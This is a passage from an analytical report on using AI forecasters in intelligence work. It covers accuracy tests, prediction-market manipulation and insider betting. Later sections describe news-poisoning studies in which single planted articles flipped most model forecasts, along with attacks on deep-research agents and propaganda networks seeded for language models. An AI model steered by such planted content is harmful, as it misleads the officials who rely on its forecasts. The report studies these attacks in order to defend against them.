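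FutureEval's results address much of this. Its professionals were forecasting in 2026 and could talk to one another, yet they finished almost level with the bots. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin". That was true of the results up to 2025 but not of the spring analysis published in September. The point about updating still stands, because FutureEval scores each forecast only once, when the question closes. In the ACE tournament, people who updated often were the most accurate, but machines can update every hour at little cost, so a longer test might favour either side.

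Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Alur and colleagues make a similar complaint about ForecastBench questions on chess players' ratings. Good Judgment would rather have decision makers nominate the questions. It also says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its own client work, admittedly a small sample.

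One serious objection is that AI forecasters may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives every entrant, human or AI, a market price from ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 resolved forecasts to work out how much copying would earn. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a perfect forecaster scores 100. In August 2026 the index on market questions stood as follows:

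| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models would have done better by copying the market price than by making their own forecasts. Dominus then compared 527 forecasters with the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 were reliably worse and none was reliably better. The comparison slightly favored the market, because ForecastBench's scoring uses the price on the day the forecasts are due, which is ten days more recent than the price the entrants saw.

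Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two such results among so many forecasters. But the Institute and Good Judgment had singled out these two before Dominus ran any tests, so both probably have a small edge.

The second row of the table should worry an intelligence agency. There is no public market on whether a garrison in a small country will mutiny, and without a market price the test models did little better than always answering 50%. Those models lack the leading systems' research tools, so an AI forecaster with good search should do much better. How much better is unclear, because a system that can search the web can usually find a market price if one exists. Its scores may therefore not show how well it would do without one. Good Judgment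 describes a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions in which the AI matched the market, but the AI's explanation for one of its forecasts was that it had relied heavily on market trackers.

A forecaster that loses to the market can still be useful to an agency that has a market or a crowd of its own. The usual way to use one is to move the existing forecast part of the way towards the model's:

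combined forecast = market + λ × (model − market)

A model that is less accurate than the market can still improve a combined forecast if the truth tends to lie on the model's side of the market price. Suppose the model always differs from the market by ten percentage points, and the truth is on average two points from the market price in the model's direction. The best weight on the model, λ, is then 0.2, so a market price of 40% and a model forecast of 50% give a combined forecast of 42%. The model alone would have an average Brier score 0.006 worse than the market's, while the combination's would be 0.0004 better.

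Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested language models on 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* Their best model, which had no search, had a Brier score almost 25% worse than the existing market, crowd or statistical forecast. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing one still improved it by 3.35%. Alur and colleagues got a similar result with a much stronger system on 1,610 questions from a busy public market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone.

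Tiwari and colleagues found that the models moved the forecast most when the market was thin or the crowd was small, as they would be in a market of cleared staff. The models added only about half as much if they saw the existing forecast before answering. An agency should therefore collect the models' forecasts before showing them the crowd's, if it shows them the crowd's at all.

### Tests on war and conflict

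ForecastBench draws some of its dataset questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and FutureEval includes questions on geopolitics and nuclear risks. But their headline scores combine all subjects. FutureEval covers 17 subjects, so if Metaculus had spread the 99 shared questions evenly, about six would have concerned geopolitics. That is too few to show whether machines match people on geopolitics.

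The largest test devoted to conflict gave poor results, though it used old models. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, whether fighting in 22 countries would escalate, meaning that deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. This happened in 132 of 660 cases. The models received only the name of the country and the dates, with no news.

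Nemkova measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of escalations caught, and runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as predicting escalation every time. Llama scored 0.374, and a simple regression on recent deaths and similar figures scored 0.402.

Llama and GPT-4o both seem to have based their forecasts on the country, regardless of the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news relative to their level of violence, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five escalations that occurred there, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

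The comparison favors the regression, which had up-to-date figures. But when Nemkova gave the models the trend in violent events over the previous three months, GPT-4o's score fell to 0.168 and Llama's to 0.252. These results are weak evidence about current systems, which are far more capable and can search for information. An agency could also show the regression's forecast to the AI forecaster, or average the two forecasts.

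A better model will not remove the gap in news coverage. Nemkova counted 63.9 English-language articles for each recorded conflict event in Israel and 0.29 in Myanmar. A system that depends on searching English-language news will find little information about events in Myanmar. The gap also affects scoring, because ACLED relies partly on news reports. If nobody reports a massacre, a question about whether one would occur resolves "no", and a forecaster who gave it a low probability gets a good score.

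*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested newer models on the war that began in the Middle East in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. The test used 42 questions with checkable answers and 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, and gave the models only the news available at each moment. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics, such as the effects of damage to oil facilities, than on ambiguous politics among many governments. At first they expected the fighting to be contained quickly, but they moved towards predicting a longer war as the news came in. Some had anticipated the escalation before the first strikes.

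That last finding is encouraging but weak, because the researchers chose moments they already knew were turning points. A model that always predicted things would get worse would have looked accurate that week. Measuring false alarms would require asking the same questions during crises that subsided. Li and colleagues say they did not design the study as a forecasting benchmark.

The case for trusting AI forecasters on war rests mostly on their record on other subjects. That record is reasonable evidence, since superforecasters' skill carried over between many political and economic questions. A few hundred resolved questions about coups, ceasefires and troop movements, with AI and human forecasts made on the same day, would be much better evidence.

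### Rare events, long horizons and secret evidence

Even a few hundred questions would not be enough to measure accuracy on the rarest dangers. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance on each question, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 3%. An official whose decision threshold is 2% would act only on the second forecast.

When no attack happens, the 3% forecast has the worse Brier score, by 0.0009 − 0.0001 = 0.0008. When an attack does happen, it has the better score, by 0.9801 − 0.9409 = 0.0392. On average the 3% forecast is worse by

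0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392 = 0.0004

This is tiny compared with how much the gap varies from question to question, which has a standard deviation of

0.04 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.00398

The standard error of the average gap over *n* independent questions is 0.00398/√*n*. The expected gap of 0.0004 reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when √*n* is 1.96 × 0.00398/0.0004 = 19.5, which takes about 380 questions.

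If the true rate is 1% and a forecaster always says 3%, a test with 380 questions would miss the error about half the time, and catching it four times in five takes about 780. The opposite mistake, always saying 1% when the true rate is 3%, is more dangerous and harder to detect. Catching it half the time takes about 1,120 questions.

An agency that asked about 20 countries every month would reach 380 questions in 19 months. If it instead asked once a year about the coming year, it would need 19 years to reach 380 and 56 years to reach 1,120. The questions also have to be independent, and crises in neighbouring countries are not. FutureEval's 99 shared questions are far too few for this purpose. Many bots also could not distinguish between very small risks, because most winning systems, according to Metaculus, set a minimum and a maximum probability. A system with a 2% minimum gives the same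 probability to a one-in-fifty danger and a one-in-a-thousand danger.

An agency can partly solve this problem by scoring forecasts of events that often precede an attack, such as border clashes, mobilisations and the withdrawal of diplomats' families. These events happen often enough to build a record within a year or two. That record would show how well the forecaster predicts the warning signs, but not whether it accurately estimates how often they lead to war.

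Accuracy over long horizons is hard to test. FutureEval's spring questions had all resolved by May, while defence planners want to know about the next five or ten years. A ten-year forecast takes ten years to check, and by then nobody will be using the model that made it. Testing a current model on old questions doesn't work well either, because it may have learned the outcomes in training or may find articles written after the event when it searches. Alur and colleagues built a filter to catch such leaks. A model whose training ended in 2023 could be tested fairly on questions about the three years since, but it would be weaker than the one the agency wants to use.

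Good results over a few months may also not carry over to fast-changing subjects. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In one of Alexander's examples, from summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Forecasts that start from past rates will make the same kind of mistake about any new weapon or tactic that spreads quickly. The same systems have also done worse on conditional forecasts than on plain ones.

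All of these tests used public information. An AI forecaster on a classified network would search the agency's own files, which may contain only one report on a subject, from a source who may be lying. It would lose most of the benefit of comparing many news outlets. But it could read every cable on a country in an hour, which no analyst can do, so using secret evidence could make it either more or less accurate relative to people.

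An agency could test how much its own files improve an AI forecaster's accuracy by running the same forecaster twice on the same questions, once with only public sources and once with the files added, while cleared analysts record their own probabilities. The two runs would differ only in evidence, whereas the ICPM and the Good Judgment Project also used different forecasting methods.

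## How easily can a forecasting market be manipulated?

AI forecasters often rely on market prices, so anyone who can move a price may also be able to move an AI's forecast. Prices in small markets are easy to move. Researchers have done it for $2 or less each time, and the effect was still visible two months later. Prices in busy markets are harder to move, but the money at stake gives people a reason to tamper with the source used to decide which bets win, or to bet using secrets they have sworn to keep.

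### Trading to move the price

In 2003 Senator Wyden worried that terrorists would trade in PAM to mislead the authorities. The standard reply is that a manipulator has to trade at bad prices, and the people who trade against him gain what he loses. Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this mathematically in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. Their manipulator cares about the price as well as about money, and the other traders don't know what price he wants. The more uncertain they are, the more a trader can earn by knowing what the contract is really worth. More people then find it worth paying for information, and prices can end up more accurate than they would be without him.

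The argument depends on how much the manipulator loses. Under the logarithmic scoring rule with *b* = 100, pushing a price from 50% to 70% costs $51.10, as in the earlier example. If the true chance is still 50%, the contracts pay out $42.40 on average, so the manipulator loses about $8.70. An informed trader who pushes the price back to 50% gains the same amount on average.

That is too little to attract informed traders, and a trivial loss for a government. Even if somebody corrected the price every day, a state could push it back up daily for a month for about $260. The cost of a push rises in proportion to *b*. With *b* at one million, it would be about $87,000, enough to pay for serious research, but the sponsor could then lose up to $693,000.

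A smaller push can do more harm. Suppose a ministry closes its embassy when the chance of an attack is above 10%, and the price and the true chance are both 12%. With *b* = 100, pushing the price down to 8% costs 95 cents on average and keeps the embassy open. A government hiding an attack it has already decided on would lose more, about $41, because it would be betting against something it knows will happen.

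Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006 by paying some traders a bonus that depended on the median price. Those traders bid higher, but the others allowed for this by changing the prices at which they would trade, and accuracy did not suffer. This defence works only if honest traders suspect manipulation and guess its direction. In another laboratory experiment, Deck, Lin and Porter (*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, 2011) found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading observers could stop prices from reflecting what the other traders knew. Since Porter worked on both experiments, the results probably differ because of the manipulators' budgets and motives. A hostile state looks more like the manipulators in the later experiment.

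An adversary may be able to make a market less useful without trading in it, by leading decision-makers to suspect manipulation. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers could base decisions on a market's prices. When the market had manipulators, the managers made too little use of the prices. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions when nobody was manipulating the market.

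The most reassuring evidence from real markets comes from American elections. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied large trades meant to shift the odds in three markets: Wall Street betting from 1880 to 1944, the Iowa Electronic Markets, and the online exchange TradeSports. They also placed 15 bets of their own in Iowa's markets on the 2000 presidential election. Prices moved at first but soon returned to about where they had been. The historical cases are hard to judge because nobody knows where the price would have gone without the trades. The experiment was also small, with 15 bets on a single election.

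Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency that they could turn into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 markets, many of them on politics and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, using only markets whose price they could move by five percentage points for $2 or less. They bought "yes" in a random third until the price rose by five points, bought "no" in another third until it fell by five, and left the rest alone.

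Each market had at least ten traders, and the average was 27. The bets opened a ten-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. Other traders undid only part of this effect, and the gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. It persisted even though automated traders looking for mispriced contracts did much of the trading on Manifold.

Some markets recovered faster than others:

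| Type of market | Share of the push undone after a week | Share undone in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| More traders than the typical market | 33% | 17% |
| More total trading than the typical market | 31% | 19% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all four are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts. The differences also help explain why elections look safer. A strange price stands out in a presidential election market because there are opinion polls, rival markets and thousands of traders who already have a view of the odds, none of which exist for a question about a garrison in a small country.

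Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 real-money markets, with pushes of four points that cost $15.72 on average. The gap seemed to close faster, though the sample was too small to be sure, and prices in the "yes" group were still higher on every day they recorded. They think their results understate the danger, because they bet only once in each market and a determined manipulator could bet repeatedly. Nobody has run the same experiment on markets worth millions of dollars. A push would cost far more there, but so would undoing it, and other traders might take such an expensive bet as a sign that the bettor had information they lacked.

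A closed market like the ICPM keeps foreign traders out, but it has few traders and often no outside price to check against, so a manipulated price might last a long time. The most likely manipulator would be an official who wants a policy approved. Polls are harder to manipulate once forecasters have track records, because the formula that combines the forecasts gives little weight to new or inaccurate forecasters. A manipulator would have to forecast well for a year or two before a false forecast had much effect.

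### Tampering with the source that settles the bet

In November 2025, Polymarket paid people who had bet that Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month, although Russia had not done so. Polymarket settled such bets using an online map of the front line produced by the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington, and somebody had changed the map.

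In one Polymarket market, users bet on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town by a set date. Russian forces were on the outskirts, and hardly anyone expected the town to fall in time. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that users had put $1.3 million into the market and that some stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents for a contract paying $1. Then a think tank's map of the war showed Russia in control of a key intersection, and the market paid out. By the next morning, the map no longer showed the advance. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported the story.

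In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), issued on 17 November, the Institute for the Study of War called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised to the map's users, but did not mention betting. The institute began adding a note to the map while staff are changing it and another when the day's version is final. It separately told 404 Media that it strongly objected to the use of its maps for betting and had never consented to it. On 18 November it removed a geospatial researcher's name from its map credits and website. One unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher, which the institute has not confirmed.

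Nobody has shown publicly that whoever made the edit had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had. According to 404 Media, the map showed the advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington, but the institute dates the edit to the following night. Polymarket users also complained that, just before another bet closed, a map from 29 October showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk when rival maps did not. That could have been an honest disagreement, since front lines are hard to locate.

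The traders who bet against a Russian capture were right about the battle, as Ukraine was still fighting for Myrnohrad after the payout. But a contract pays according to what its resolution source shows, so its price is a forecast of what that source will show. This usually makes little difference, but it matters most for very unlikely events, because a false report can be more likely than the event itself.

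The betting also put at risk a source that governments use. Lawmakers, soldiers and newspapers rely on the institute's maps, and a false advance could mislead them as well, even if it stayed up only overnight. PAM would have been a less tempting target because of its low betting limits, and the team had planned to pay the Economist Intelligence Unit to judge its outcomes. The people who make war maps have not agreed to judge bets. Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* reports that when a tool for Polymarket users added the map made by DeepState, a Ukrainian group, DeepState protested that it had not authorised this, and the tool's makers removed the map and apologised.

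The false advance at Myrnohrad stayed on the map for less than a day, so waiting 24 hours before settling the market would have stopped the payout. Requiring two independent maps to agree would also have stopped it. But a more patient manipulator could still corrupt a source through small changes that its editors overlook, and some events, such as secret troop movements, have only one source.

### Betting on secrets

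On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Prosecutors say that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant, had helped plan the raid since about 8 December and had signed agreements to keep such operations secret. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, he opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and spent about $33,000 on some 13 bets. He bet "yes" every time, on questions such as whether Maduro would be out and whether American forces would be in Venezuela by 31 January. He allegedly profited by about $409,881.

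The last bets came on 2 January, the day before the raid, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Prosecutors say Van Dyke withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and three days later asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email. Polymarket says it reported the trading to the authorities.

On 23 April 2026, the Justice Department announced three charges against Van Dyke under the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and similar contracts, along with charges of wire fraud and making an unlawful money transfer. He pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. According to *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*, a Reuters report published in the Jerusalem Post that day, the trial is expected to take less than two weeks. His lawyers have not admitted that he made the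 trades, but have suggested that he could have relied on public information and that the military's policy on such betting was unclear.

If the allegations are true, the bets improved the market's forecast. A profit of $409,881 on $33,000 means the winning contracts cost at most 7.5 cents each on average, while somebody on the planning team would have put the chance of a raid far higher. Suppose a few thousand dollars of buying moved a price from 7% to 12%. Since the raid happened, the Brier score for that forecast would improve from 0.86 to 0.77. For anyone who wants accurate prices, the market would have worked as its designers intended, by paying people to reveal what they know.

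But Venezuelan officers could see the same price. If moving the president to another house would do them a tenth of the harm his capture would, they should move him once the chance of a raid passes 10%, and the soldier's bets would have pushed the market's estimate just past that point. The information that made the market more accurate could also have warned them, so a market can't gain that accuracy without the leak. Nobody has shown that Venezuelan officials noticed anything, and press reports of odd trading appeared only after the raid.

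Insider betting also makes manipulation easier, because traders who suspect a leak may trust the market price over their own beliefs. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who stuck to their own beliefs undid about 40% of a five-point push to the price, while traders who took the market price as their new belief undid none of it. People who have read about the Maduro bets have good reason to treat a sudden purchase by a new account as a leak. A government could therefore buy "yes" on a raid it has no intention of carrying out and make an enemy guard the wrong place.

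### War markets and American law

PAM would have opened with 100 testers, each with $100. By mid-November 2025, Meduza reports, Polymarket had nearly 100 active markets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake. The most popular, on whether there would be a ceasefire by the end of the year, had drawn $44 million, and markets on single battles had drawn as much as $5 million. Private companies now run huge markets that are much closer to what the senators denounced in 2003 than PAM was.

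Other trades have looked like insider betting. A group of new accounts won hundreds of thousands of dollars on well-timed bets that the United States and Iran would agree to a ceasefire on 7 April 2026, according to an Associated Press investigation described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On the day the story appeared, the White House warned its staff not to trade on private information.

The main regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), filed its own civil case against Van Dyke. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026), it was the agency's first insider-trading case over event contracts and its first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule", which Congress passed in 2010 to ban trading on information misappropriated from the government.

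All of this depends on whether a bet on a raid is a "swap", a financial contract that the CFTC oversees. The CFTC says it is, because the bet's value depends on an event with possible economic consequences, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading*. Van Dyke's lawyers say it is plain gambling. Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026) reports that Judge Margaret Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth at a hearing in October. She also thought that misusing classified information was the core of the alleged crime, and that "the swap is just part of it". She later refused to dismiss the case but left the swap question for the trial. The answer could decide three of the five charges, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused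 of winning $400,000* (2026).

Courts have also not settled the wider question of whether prediction-market contracts are swaps. *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in another Manhattan case, in November 2026, a federal judge refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against Novig, a sports prediction exchange. The ruling may not help Van Dyke, because a war is easier to connect with the economy than a football match is. If the contracts are swaps, the exchanges have an argument for escaping state gambling laws, but federal insider-trading rules apply to their customers. If the prosecutors persuade the court that the contracts are swaps, that would therefore help the exchanges too.

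Congress could avoid the argument by restricting officials instead of contracts. Days after the Maduro raid, Representative Ritchie Torres of New York introduced a bill to bar federal officials and employees from trading event contracts when their jobs give them relevant inside information. A separate power, also from 2010, lets the CFTC block contracts on war, terrorism or assassination that it finds contrary to the public interest. Blocking them would remove much of the reward for tampering with a map or betting on a raid, though some trading would move to exchanges abroad.

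### What carries over to AI forecasters

An AI forecaster has no traders, so nobody can change its probability directly by trading. But if it reads market prices, a manipulator can change its forecast by moving the price. Averaging several agents does not help, since they all find the same price. Waiting a few days does not help either, because the effects of manipulation on Manifold lasted longer than that.

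An agency can have the system make one forecast without market prices and another with them. If the two differ greatly, the agency has reason to check who has been trading and how much money moved the price. The system should also give little weight to a market that has had no trades for a day or has only a dozen participants. The drawback is that these markets cover the obscure questions on which the system has the least other evidence.

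Markets have some protection against manipulation because a trader who spots a false price can make money, however little, by correcting it. Nobody earns anything by correcting an AI forecast, so an agency would have to pay people to look for errors. For example, it could give a small team a bonus for each forecast the team shows to be wrong because of a manipulated input.

A false resolution can also distort how forecasters are later scored and adjusted. An AI forecaster that had given Russia a 0.3% chance of taking Myrnohrad would have received a Brier score of 0.99, close to the worst possible, for a sensible forecast. Over 100 questions, that error would add about 0.01 to its average score. The distortion is worse for rare events. Among 100 questions that each have a 1% chance, one false "yes" raises the expected number of recorded events from one to about two, and an adjustment fitted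 to that record would raise the AI's later forecasts of similar events. An agency should therefore keep dated copies of its resolution sources and recheck every surprising outcome before using it to score or adjust forecasts.

An AI forecaster can also leak secrets without placing a bet. Suppose it reads operational files and its probability of a raid jumps from 7% to 90% overnight. Anyone who can see that number has learned about the raid without opening the files, and could bet on it that evening. The agency needs to classify the probability at the same level as the most sensitive file behind it and record everyone who looks it up.

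## Can planted news move an AI forecaster, and what stops it?

Moving a market price costs money, but anyone who can publish an article can give false evidence to an AI forecaster that searches open news. Publishing false articles to change an AI forecaster's probability is called news poisoning. In the experiments so far, one invented article was usually enough to change the probability once the forecaster had read it.

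False news fools traders too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a fake press release from 2021 that announced a deal between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. But anyone who doubted the release could sell Litecoin at the higher price and profit from the denial. Nobody can profit that way from spotting a wrong number in a ministry's briefing.

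The attacker has to know roughly what the forecaster will be asked. Agencies keep their questions secret, but a government massing troops on a border can guess that its neighbours are asking whether it will invade.

A planted article can also mislead a model without hidden commands. Much work on AI security tries to catch web pages that contain instructions to the model, such as an order to send money somewhere. Schlichtkrull (2025) points out in *Attacks by Content* that software looking for hidden instructions will miss a page that misleads the model just by lying to it.

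### What one false article did

Zhang and Stadie tested five models from five companies: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.3 Flash. They collected real news from nine two-week periods in 2026 and wrote or gathered questions it might help answer. Of these, 183 were about share prices, and 308 came from prediction markets and forecasting sites and covered sports, politics and economic releases. For each question, they chose a direction in advance and had another model write one article about an invented event that pointed that way.

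In the first test, the researchers placed the false article at the top of the five passages the model read before forecasting. They then counted how many forecasts that had pointed away from the article's direction now pointed towards it, which for a yes-or-no question means crossing 50%. The article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts on share prices and 74% on the market questions. Some of these reversals are noise, because a model can answer differently each time. When the forecaster was run twice without the false article, 17% of share-price forecasts reversed, and about 5% of market forecasts reversed when the forecaster had not seen the article.

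To test whether any new document would change a forecast, Zhang and Stadie replaced the false article with a genuine one from the same fortnight. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on share prices and 17% on the market questions, compared with 64% and 52% for the false one. So about a third of the effect came from adding a document, and the rest from the invented event.

This control doesn't show that the models are more easily swayed by false news than by true news, because the genuine articles were ordinary stories, while the false ones reported something important that bore directly on the question. One system forecast that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After it found an invented report of a surprise $2.5 billion fine, it forecast a 2.4% fall. Lowering the forecast would have been sensible if the fine had been real, but the model had no way to check.

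Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. A model has little information about events after its training ended, so it has little basis for telling true news from invented news.

### Better search finds the false article

The first test guaranteed that the forecaster read the article. In the second, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let each system search for itself. They compared a forecaster that searches once with rebuilt versions of two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and the Grok system that xAI entered in ForecastBench. (Stadie is also an author of the AIA Forecaster paper.) Both use several agents or runs that search separately. Each cell below gives the share of runs that found the false article, followed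 by the share of opposing forecasts that reversed:

| Subject | Single search | AIA Forecaster design | Grok design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic releases | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

The two leading designs found the article in about 90% of runs, because they use many agents that ask different things and together find almost everything on a subject. That thoroughness is a large part of why they forecast well. The false article did the most damage to both designs on politics, the subject closest to security questions.

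Averaging the agents' answers diluted the false article's influence a little, since each agent had read about 22 passages instead of five. It could not do much more because most of the agents had read the same false article.

The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor that runs extra searches when its agents disagree. In 29% of the runs where Zhang and Stadie had put the false article into the search results, the supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor can replace the agents' average forecast only when it is highly confident. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the false article, which its own extra searches had found. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests with software tools, where models could act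 on false notices that they had explicitly said they distrusted.

The 90% figure may be too high for the open web. The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, so a false article had far less competition than it would online. Even in these small archives, searches found the false article in only 5% of cases when the question was whether a price would pass some level, because the archive's many genuine price reports ranked above it.

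Security questions will often have the opposite problem. Nemkova found that English-language news covers very little of the violence in Myanmar, so a false report about a Myanmar garrison might be most of what a search finds. The places where an agency most needs help from an AI forecaster are probably among the easiest to plant false news about.

Contradictory false articles made the forecaster more decisive. Zhang and Stadie gave it two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions, expecting forecasts too weak to act on, but the share of such forecasts fell from 68% with no false articles to 31% with two. The forecaster mentioned the conflict in its written reasoning in 83% of cases, yet its forecast still came out firmly on one side. An adversary who only wanted to cause confusion could therefore cause a confident mistake, without being able to choose which one.

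### Older models and more articles

Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a larger test on much weaker models in *The Corroboration Illusion*. They built three forecasters on small models that anyone can download, and tested them on 500 settled questions from ForecastBench with 17.4 million news articles. Among forecasts that were on the opposite side of 50% from the one the attacker wanted, one planted article per question moved 56% to the attacker's side. Three articles moved 70%, and ten moved 89%.

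Some of this movement is noise too. When one forecaster ran twice with no planted articles, 12% of its forecasts crossed the line. Adding five balanced articles on the topic moved as many as about 30% of forecasts across it. Five slanted articles moved another 41% to 54% beyond the effect of the balanced ones.

Twenty of the questions came from INFER, the policy forecasting site that RAND later took over. Five articles moved 70% of the forecasts on them. The sample is too small to conclude much, but being about policy doesn't seem to have protected these questions.

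The publisher's name made almost no difference. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the collection, and the forecast shifted by an average of 21 to 22 percentage points each time. They conclude that the forecaster ignores where a story comes from. But the label may have been lost before the model made its forecast, because their system first summarized each article as bullet points.

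They also tried a more careful forecaster. Its instructions told it to rely on how often such events happen and to be sceptical of reports with a single source, and it kept only the most relevant articles. With no planted news it was more accurate than the ordinary version, with a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.250. But five planted articles moved 77% of its forecasts across the line, compared with 74% for the ordinary version. The attacker had written the articles to fit the question, so strict screening for relevance was more likely to remove genuine news than false news. On average, 3.7 of the five articles the forecaster kept were planted.

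Neither study showed the false articles to human forecasters. Analysts might have doubted them, or they might have believed them at about the same rate as the AI forecasters did. Analysts can, however, check a report by calling the embassy.

### Planted material on the live web

Both pairs of researchers kept their false articles off the internet, so evidence about real attacks has to come from elsewhere. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes a network of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda and is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which Lu and Zhang's news collection also came.

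*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a test by the British think tank Demos. Its researchers took 50 claims from a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and asked five companies' models about them in English, French and German. About 17% of the answers endorsed the claims or repeated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 31% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. *AI Manipulation*, a page by Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, puts the number of answers at 3,000.

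Some of those models were old, and OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired its model that was tested. The claims were also lurid, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Such claims should be easier for a model to reject than a dull story about a brigade cancelling its leave, which is what a competent intelligence service would be more likely to plant.

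Companies already do something similar for profit. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, drawing on a BBC report, describes firms paying consultants to spread flattering blog posts so that chatbots will recommend those firms. Miller counts more than 50 companies that specialise in getting material into AI answers. A government could hire such specialists rather than develop the methods itself.

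*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested AI systems that write research reports from many web searches. As few as 13 words added to a single user-editable web page could make the systems pick up the attacker's material in 57% to 76% of runs and cite it in 38% to 51% of their reports. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

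### How a good record can hide the damage

Planted news can change a forecaster's answers without lowering its overall accuracy, so an agency might not notice the poisoning by tracking accuracy. On Zhang and Stadie's share-price questions, the forecaster got the direction right 48% of the time without the false article and 52% with it. But when the article pointed the wrong way, accuracy dropped from 50% to 15%, and when it pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The attacker had chosen directions without knowing the outcome and was right about half the time, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

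This result depends partly on the questions. Predicting whether a share will rise over the next few days is close to guessing, and 48% is no better than a coin toss, so the forecaster had no skill to lose. A forecaster that was normally right 75% of the time would have fallen to around 50%, and its owner would probably have noticed.

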